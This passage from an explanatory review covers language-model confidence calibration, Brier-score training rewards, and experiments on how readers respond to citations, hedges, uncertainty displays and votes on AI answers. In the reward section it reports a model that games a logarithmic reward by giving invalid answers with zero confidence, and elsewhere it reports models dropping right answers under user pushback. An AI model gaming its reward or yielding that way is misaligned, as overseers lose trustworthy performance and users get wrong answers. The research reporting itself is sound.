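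Kumaran and colleagues then blocked particular routes between tokens. Blocking the route from the question and answer to the rating changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than blocking the route from an unimportant token. Blocking the route from the line break changed it up to 21% of the time. This suggests that the model forms an assessment as it finishes the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The effects were partial, and they accept that other routes probably contribute.

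The stored assessment also contained information that the token probabilities lacked. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal numbers at the line break explained 38%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's stated confidence leaves out some of the information in its internal signal. This agrees with Cacioli's probe results, but a signal with more information isn't necessarily more accurate. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

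Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with about three billion parameters each. They collected cases where the model had given a wrong answer with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, left every other word unchanged, and asked for the confidence again. In some cases the model stated much lower confidence in the right answer than it had in its own wrong one.

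Comparing the internal numbers in those pairs traced the inflation to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, reduced the model's internal preference for high numbers over low ones by 74% to 79% on these cases. Mostly the same components appeared on different sets of questions, which suggests that the inflation is general to the model and not specific to one test.

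Adjusting ten of the components while the model wrote its confidence cut the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But the stated confidence may not have become more informative, since Speaker A's calibration error was zero.

### A reward built on the Brier score

If right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to report its confidence honestly, developers can add one. *Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, the method by Damani and colleagues mentioned earlier, asks the model for an answer and a confidence c, and pays:

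reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model earns a point for a right answer and loses its Brier score. Training compares the reward for each reply with the average for several replies to the same question. An invented group of four replies, with an average reward of 0.215, might look like this:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Brier penalty | Reward | Reward minus average |
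| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| Right | 60% | 0.16 | 0.84 | +0.63 |
| Wrong | 40% | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0.81 | −0.81 | −1.03 |

The software divides the last column by the spread of the rewards. Replies with positive values then become more likely and the others less likely, with the largest drop for the confident wrong answer.

The formula prevents a model from gaining reward by giving bad answers and admitting that they are bad. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². An answer more likely to be right therefore has a higher expected reward, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero.

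Not every scoring rule has this property. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the Brier penalty can never exceed 1, but a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and is given with 30% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so it is the better choice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reports this behavior on a toy prediction task. Under the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

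Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, using maths questions for training. The table shows averages over eight sets of maths questions and eight sets from other subjects, mostly general knowledge with some reading and reasoning.

| Training | Maths: right | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Other: right | Other: calibration error | Other: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
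| None (original model) | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 44% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Brier-score reward | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Brier-score reward after preparation | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 46% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On maths, the Brier-score reward more than halved the calibration error without reducing accuracy. The table also shows an improvement in AUROC, but this is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' plot of one training run, in which the calibration error falls but AUROC does not rise.

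The reward did not eliminate the hard-easy effect. Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency, before training, to state high confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces, so a model that almost never writes "20%" has almost no chance to learn when 20% would be right.

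Their remedy is the preparation in the last row of the table. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question 50 times. Each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 replies that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the right replies get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which average out at the true 40%. The model trains on equal numbers of replies at each target, so low targets appear as often as high ones. It learns to state confidence from all the replies but learns reasoning only from the right ones, to avoid imitating mistakes.

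Cacioli's failed first attempt supports their diagnosis. Cacioli trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so almost all the targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

### New subjects, long answers and later turns

The improvement from training on maths only partly carried over to other subjects. Even with the preparation, the calibration error on those subjects was 0.18, meaning that stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 18 points on average. AUROC reached only 0.71, or 0.74 with the best of the five training methods Wang and colleagues tried. This is roughly what Yona, Geva and Matias would expect, since their argument concerns factual questions. A model can find signs of an error in its own working in maths, but it can't work out a fact it never learned, such as someone's birthday.

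The reward is harder to apply to long answers because it requires a single verdict of right or wrong. That suits a maths problem with one final number, however long the reasoning, but a page of advice might make ten separate claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. One percentage for the page wouldn't tell a reader which claim to check.

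The closest evidence concerns long reasoning and doesn't involve the Brier-score reward. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had another model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning model's working sounded, from 0 to 1. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right on 62.8% of competition maths problems, and its steps averaged 0.83 for decisiveness. On a set of very hard expert questions, it was right 6.3% of the time and its steps averaged 0.68. The two figures needn't match, because a solution that ends up wrong can contain many correct steps. But a reader who judged the working on the hard questions by its tone would have had little warning that most of the answers were wrong. Training a model to reason did not by itself bring its wording closer to its internal confidence, and prompts that had helped ordinary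 models mostly didn't help reasoning models.

Calibration can also worsen when users push back. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42 on trivia. In a separate analysis using that model's token probabilities, far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the cases where its confidence rose after the challenge, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

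Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on the models' internal numbers, using conversations of several turns, instead of retraining the models to state better confidence figures. After the challenge, the probe's calibration error for Llama on trivia was 0.02. Their experiment doesn't test whether the Brier-score reward would hold up under the same pressure. The probe's estimate isn't part of the model's reply, so a user would see it only if the developer chose to display it.

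## How readers respond to signals on AI answers

A developer with a good estimate of a model's confidence still has to decide how to display it, and readers may overlook the display, misread it or give it too much weight. They may do the same with links to sources, ratings from other users and explanations. Researchers have tested all of these on AI answers, but some measured how much people trusted an answer, some whether people adopted it, and some whether people reached the correct answer.

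### Warier or more accurate

People can become warier of an AI without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, a reader's accuracy is:

accuracy = a × (share of right answers followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose readers follow 80% of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and a warning lowers this to 70%. If the AI is right half the time, readers are right on 50% of questions with or without the warning. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the warning lowers their accuracy from 74% to 66%.

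A helpful signal has to reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) by more than it increases under-reliance (rejecting right ones). How much more depends on how often the AI is right. When it is right 90% of the time, rejecting one more percentage point of the right answers cancels out the benefit of catching nine more percentage points of the wrong ones.

### Links, highlighting and ratings on AI search results

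Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested sources, uncertainty and other people's ratings in one experiment. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI search answers to nine queries. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

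Everyone read the same text. One group of about 800 people saw it as a plain AI answer, and another saw it as an ordinary search result, supposedly not written by AI. Each of the other four groups saw the AI answer with one addition: reference links, coloured highlighting, feedback from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

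| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference links, compared with none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One invalid link, compared with all valid | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting, compared with none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange highlighting only, compared with orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Social feedback, compared with none | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
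| Negative feedback, compared with positive | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Explanation of AI search, compared with none | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Ordinary search result, compared with AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |

All of these effects are small on a seven-point scale, and some are less certain than the main analysis suggests. That analysis compared groups as if each person's nine ratings came from separate people. Li and Aral also ran a stricter check, reshuffling people between the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such differences. The effect of references on trust remained significant, but its p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.03. The difference in trust between AI and ordinary search was no longer significant (p = 0.27). The evidence that people trust AI search less is therefore mainly that they were less willing to share its results.

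References raised trust whether or not they were all valid. Li and Aral replaced one link in each answer to seven of the queries. For five queries the new link was broken, and for two it led to an irrelevant page. People trusted these answers about as much as the ones with good links. The test covered only one bad link in an otherwise sound answer, and readers can't tell that a link is broken without clicking it. People who saw references averaged only about a third of a click more per page than people who saw none, so most of them can't have opened many links.

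Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they had chosen to check, so they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

The highlighting in Li and Aral's study was closer to a warning that a claim is disputed than to a model's stated confidence. Li and Aral describe the colours as revealing the AI's confidence in its own conclusions, but they added them by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. They told participants that the colours reflected whether Google Search had found similar or different content. If the warnings were well placed, participants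 may have been sensible to trust the marked answers less.

Nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting, so the experiment can't show the effect of displaying high confidence on its own. Li and Aral report that trust fell both with orange alone and with the two colours together. But if each version appeared on about half the pages, the figures in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 and that the two colours together barely changed it.

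The social feedback was one sentence giving the percentage of users who had found AI information on the topic helpful. It referred to the topic rather than the specific answer because each AI answer may be unique. The percentages were random, between 65 and 95 for positive feedback and between 5 and 35 for negative. They had no connection with the quality of the answer, so their likelihood ratio was 1 by design. People still trusted answers more when the percentage was high, so they used a signal with no validity, as readers did with the fake upvotes on the news site. The effects of positive and negative feedback roughly cancelled out, so feedback as a whole had no detectable effect.

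Participants in this experiment never had to make a decision, and most of the policy questions had no agreed answer. The results measure trust and willingness to share, and do not show whether any of the additions would help people decide correctly. Li and Aral also warned everyone at the start that some information might be fictitious, which may have made people more suspicious than usual.

### Sources on questions with right answers

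In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the decisions of 308 participants on eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta, which was right on four of the eight. The answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

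The first two rows of the table give the results. The other rows are calculated from those results using the accuracy formula. The last row is also based on the assumption that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which they might not.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers followed | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
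| Readers' accuracy, AI right on 50% | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Readers' accuracy, AI right on 90% | 63% | 72% | 69% | 74% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which made them more accurate. The improvement was modest, since people with sources still followed about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

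The last row is closer to the situation of someone asking a current model ordinary questions. Explanations look better than sources in this row, because persuading people to accept right answers matters more when most answers are right. Anyone who followed every answer would be right 90% of the time, well ahead of all four groups. With an AI that good, under-reliance would cause far more of these readers' errors than over-reliance.

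People also relied too little on AI in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study whose statistics imply about 27 participants. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would probably have done better by deferring to it. Explanations then made participants more confident but no more accurate.

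Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. The wrong answer to the Brazil question began by saying yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves this way. Although these explanations gave participants everything they needed to reject the answers, participants still followed 70% of them, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap, but the result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that people think an AI is less capable when its answers conflict.

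### Why the two experiments disagree about sources

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, so when Theta was wrong, its own links often contradicted it. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer for that reason. In Li and Aral's experiment, the answer stayed the same whether the links were good or bad, so a reader who found a broken link would have learned little about whether the answer was true.

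The two experiments also used different measures, but their findings on attitudes agree. When Theta was wrong, sources made participants less likely to follow it but raised their average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Participants also thought Theta had justified its wrong answers better when there were sources. A questionnaire like Li and Aral's would have shown an increase in trust but not the improvement in people's decisions.

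Much of the benefit probably came from reading the sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, and those who opened none were right 24% of the time. When it was wrong and gave no sources, participants were right about 20% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Even they were wrong in 63% of these cases, although the page they opened was probably accurate.

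Getting more people to open sources may be difficult. *MetaCues* (2026) tested prompts designed to make people engage more critically with AI search results, but they did not significantly change how many sources the 146 participants clicked. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a good explanation may make people feel they don't need to look further.

They also warn that poor sources may not help and could make a wrong answer seem more credible. Neither experiment tested links to real pages that repeated the AI's error. Readers who opened those pages would presumably become more confident in the wrong answer.

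### How often the citations hold up

The benefit of sources therefore depends on their quality, which audits have tried to measure. A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, is about something else, or is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. A page that supports the claim may still be wrong.

Early language models often invented references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites research by Agrawal and colleagues that found error rates of over 70% for the weakest model tested and under 50% for more advanced ones, including GPT-4. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because many current systems search for real pages before they answer.

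*BizSage* (2026) describes an AI system for business research and compares its citations with those of rival systems, using twenty outputs from each. Its developers found no invented references among BizSage's 894 citations, only five in one rival's outputs and only two in another's. But about 40% of the first rival's valid citations came from unrelated fields, a problem readers would have missed if they checked only whether the publications existed. The developers were testing their own product, so the comparison deserves some caution.

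It is harder to establish whether a cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of systems that search the web and write long reports. In the first, which used 100 PhD-level tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, between three and eleven citations in a report with 50 would not support their claims. The second test used 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different scoring methods, so the lower score does not mean that citations got worse.

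Links can also give a false impression of how a system produced its answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites findings by Strauss and colleagues that AI search engines sometimes give citations users cannot click, and often answer from the model's internal knowledge without searching the web.

The audits themselves can be wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that software could not trace 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models. The revised version withdraws this figure. A reader had asked how it fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures, and a second check showed that the result did not hold. The software had extracted the references from PDF files. A space lost in extraction can make a real identifier look invented, and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to a missing work.

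None of these citation audits compared right answers with wrong ones, so even a reliable audit does not show how much the presence of a link should change a reader's confidence that an answer is right. For now, the better-supported advice is to open the linked page and look for the claim.

### What the model's numbers contain and what readers pick up

Sources direct readers to information outside the model, whereas a confidence display tries to pass on information from inside it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that inside information ordinary answers already convey. They asked 301 people to read an AI's explanation of its answer and judge the probability that the answer was right. They compared these judgements with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities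 and did not show to participants. This measure differs from the stated confidence that a user can ask for.

The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
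| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but readers received almost none of it. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers. The models are old, and Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the exact figures would differ in everyday use.

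In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with three lengths (long, short, or only the answer and the statement of confidence). Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more confidence, and also when it was longer. Longer explanations did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons.

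Participants saw these styles regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the style matched the model's confidence, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because no group of readers used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Such readers might learn to rely on the hedges more, so the real effect could be larger.

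Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the AI better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases and the AI was right in 39%.

The number of answer options probably explains this. A reader who decides that the AI is wrong on one of Kim and colleagues' questions has only one other answer to choose, but with four options, a reader who correctly doubts the AI has three left and may not know which is right. Outside an experiment, that reader could look the answer up or ask someone. Better-informed doubt could therefore be more useful in everyday life than these accuracy figures suggest, provided people act on it.

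### How people take a hedge

Readers do not treat hedges as fine gradations of probability. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
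| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases may be due to chance. The drop at the top of the table is too large to be due to chance. People almost always refused to rely on an answer after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and "I'm not sure" was also the chat models' most common hedge. If a model used that phrase for answers with a 60% chance of being right, readers would reject many correct answers. As Steyvers and colleagues point out, the task was a simulated trivia game without real model answers, so it measured reactions to wording, not accuracy.

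Whether a hedge is in the first person may also affect how much readers rely on an answer. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues compared first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", with impersonal ones, such as "there is an uncertainty, but...". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the first-person hedge reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong, while the impersonal one was less effective. Relying less on wrong answers would make readers more accurate, unless the hedge also put them off too many right ones. The first-person hedge may work better because readers take it as an admission about that particular answer, whereas the impersonal one sounds like a general disclaimer.

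### Uncertainty by word, by step or for the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing uncertainty for each part of an answer instead of one figure for the whole. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with two possible answers each. Everyone saw the same replies from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no measure of uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

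- *Whole answer*: a bar showing one percentage that the model had stated.
- *Reasoning steps*: a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- *Words*: red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
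| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The shaded words were meant to warn people, but they made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This may be because most words in a fluent answer have high probabilities, even in false sentences, so a mostly unshaded page looks reassuring.

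The single percentage and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw the diagram opened fewer links and did fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty display. The paper's figures for link opening are inconsistent, so the size of that drop is unclear. One participant said checking seemed unnecessary because the AI had summarised all the key information.

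The percentages themselves may have been the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce how current methods behave, including overconfidence in wrong answers, so they did not pick replies with good uncertainty estimates. People who follow a poor signal closely won't become more accurate. With only 48 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, whichever type of explanation they saw. But even a valid confidence figure may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy on an older kind of AI. Showing the AI's confidence brought people's trust closer to its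 accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because they could not tell right from wrong among answers with the same confidence.

Results were more encouraging for AI systems that answer questions about images. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested scores for the quality of an AI's explanation, including one for how faithfully it described the image. People who saw the scores judged the AI's answers more accurately than people who saw only the explanation, and each score on its own reduced over-reliance by about 2% to 4%. People who saw the real scores also did better than people who saw random ones, so the content of the scores made the difference. This comparison is important because Li and Aral found, using random percentages, that people respond to a number even when it is meaningless.

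### Explanations and arguments against the answer

The long working that reasoning models show before an answer is another apparent sign of reliability. Palod and colleagues showed people answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly could not solve the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a reader's acceptance.

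| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 1.1 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Summary of the model's working | 66% | 51% | 1.3 |
| Full working | 75% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw a model's full working judged 60.4% of its answers correctly, exactly the same as readers who saw arguments on both sides. Readers who saw only the answer were the least accurate, at 53.8%. Compared with them, readers who saw the full working accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only one-sided explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers, and only by about four percentage points. These figures support a milder conclusion than the paper's, which is that one-sided explanations and the model's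 working persuade readers without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, most of these differences could be due to chance. Showing readers arguments on both sides still looks promising, because the group that saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers, and an objection would plausibly help a reader who can't think of one. A larger test might not show the same gain.

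Readers were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more than any other type, and the full working only 56.5% of the time. When they found the full working helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and their judgements were correct only 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they were correct 67% of the time, mainly because they rejected more answers and most of those answers were wrong. Confusing working may therefore be a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

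Comparison can make readers more critical of explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to evaluate an AI's suggestions for news headlines. Some suggestions came with explanations, a few of which the researchers had told the model to make up. When people rated the suggestions one at a time, the type of explanation made no significant difference to their trust, and even suggestions with false explanations got good ratings. When they ranked the suggestions side by side, they preferred those with explanations but placed the false explanations lower. Headlines have no right answer, so the improvement was in discernment rather than accuracy. Chat windows normally show one reply at a time, as in the first condition, where the type of explanation did not significantly affect trust.

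### No experiment on dates

None of these experiments put a date on an AI answer, and no published experiment seems to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether a visible training cutoff, or the date of the newest source, would help readers reject outdated answers.

A useful test would include old answers that are no longer right, old answers that are still right, and new answers that are wrong. If dates only made readers suspicious of everything old, they would reject the Python loop from 2009, which still works, along with the advice that doesn't. The choice of date would also matter, because a chatbot's reply is always newly written and showing the date of writing could make stale information look current.

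## Whether stated confidence can replace community judgement

If developers found a way to display confidence that made readers more accurate, they might see no need for votes at all. The argument for replacing votes has three premises:

1. Community signals matter to a reader only because they carry information about whether an answer is right.
2. A calibrated confidence figure carries information of that kind.
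3. Readers can use the figure.

If all three are true, the figure can apparently do the same work, and a model can supply one for any answer.

The conclusion needs a stronger second premise, that the confidence figure is at least as informative as the votes it replaces. As Speaker A showed, a calibrated figure can be the same for every answer, and a reader would then learn more from votes that separated right answers from wrong ones even slightly. In some fields the stronger premise is easy to meet, since accepted answers in the Java security study were insecure as often as the rest.

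### What a number leaves out

People who post rival answers and comments also give reasons, correct mistakes and explain when a method works. In *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a former contributor to Stack Overflow recalls that someone would often add a line under an old answer to warn people who had a different version.

Suppose that 90% of the people who ask a question have the new version of a program, and that the model's answer works only on that version. A stated confidence of 90% is calibrated over the whole group but misleads everyone in it, because the answer always works for people with the new version and never for the rest. Stating which version the answer requires would help them all more than the number does.

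A defender of the argument can reply that the model could write that sentence. Chatbots often mention such conditions, and a user can tell the chatbot which version they have. Stack Overflow co-founder Jeff Atwood, in Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*, credits models with a related ability to match a question to an existing answer that uses entirely different words, which spares people from asking the same thing again.

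This reply deals with much of the objection, but it relies on the model's explanation rather than its confidence figure. The model can also only warn about problems it has read about, can work out, or finds by running the code. If an update broke a method last week, somebody probably has to run into the problem and report it where others can find it.

### The model as a witness to its own answer

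A second opinion is useful because it comes from someone who might not have made the original mistake. A model rating its own answer doesn't provide this independent check, because the same fault can produce both the error and the confidence in it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Twelve of the errors come from misconceptions in its training text, and the model states 95% confidence in those answers. The other eight are guesses, which it gives with 50% confidence. It also states 95% for 76 of its right answers and 50% for the other four. A reader who ignores every answer below 90% avoids the eight wrong guesses but still accepts all twelve misconceptions. An outside checker who spots only a quarter of the errors, whatever their cause, would find three of the misconceptions and two of the guesses.

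The misconceptions are what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes", which hedging can't fix. Voters can share a misconception too, but a voter who ran the code has evidence that did not come from the answer's author.

A model's stated confidence still has some use. In the example, a reader who sees "50%" has good reason to look elsewhere. The figure helps the reader decide how far to trust the model, but it isn't independent evidence that the answer is correct.

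Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe what others say. David Hume argued in 1748 that people should believe witnesses because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. On this view, a chatbot could earn trust through a record of being right, as a person or a thermometer does. Richard Moran has argued that telling someone something is more than supplying evidence, because the speaker also takes responsibility for its truth. A chatbot can't take responsibility in any ordinary sense, and most voters don't either, since votes on Stack Overflow are anonymous. For a reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right, responsibility matters mainly because it may make people more careful.

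Gloria Origgi, a philosopher who studies reputation, argues that the more information people have access to, the more they depend on other people's evaluations of it. She says competent readers ask where a claim came from, who passed it on and which authorities vouched for it. Readers can answer some of these questions from the author's name, edits and objections on a Stack Overflow page, but none of them from a model's confidence percentage.

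### A record that somebody else keeps

The best reply to the witness objection is that an independent tester can measure the model's reliability by asking it thousands of questions, checking the answers and publishing how often it was right at each level of confidence. Readers then have an outside check on the model's stated confidence, although the figure on any one answer still comes from the model.

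In the example above, the model gave 88 answers at 95% and 76 of them were right. From the published record, readers would know to treat "95%" as 86%, and "50%" as 33%. The 86% already reflects the misconceptions, but readers couldn't tell from the record which of the 88 answers they are.

A record also has to match the reader's situation. It applies to one version of a model, to questions like those in the test and to one way of asking for the confidence figure. Developers replace their models often, and a test whose questions are public may end up in the next model's training data. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust the tester. Testers could solve these practical problems with enough money and effort. For now, the developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no such record.

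### Whether readers can use the figure

In the medical experiment described above, seeing a percentage did not make people more accurate, which counts against the third premise. Votes may be no better, since Li and Aral's participants trusted answers more when user ratings were high, even though the ratings were invented.

Developers' own accounts suggest that many of them prefer checking to either signal. Stack Overflow (2026) asked 14,304 people how much they trust the output of AI tools in their work:

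| Answer chosen | Share |
| --- | --- |
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% includes every answer except "not for most tasks" and "not sure". The two figures are not comparable because the earlier question was about accuracy. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% in 2024. A developer who doubts the accuracy of AI code but uses it after testing would have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026.

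The respondents are not typical of all developers either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Still, nearly half of them said their trust depended on being able to verify the output, which a reader who needs a reliability signal can't do. In the same survey, 93% called it at least somewhat important for AI tools to name their sources. Few seem to depend on AI alone. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reported in March that only 1% did in a short survey on learning, while half used both AI and Stack Overflow.

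### Scoring votes and confidence on the same answers

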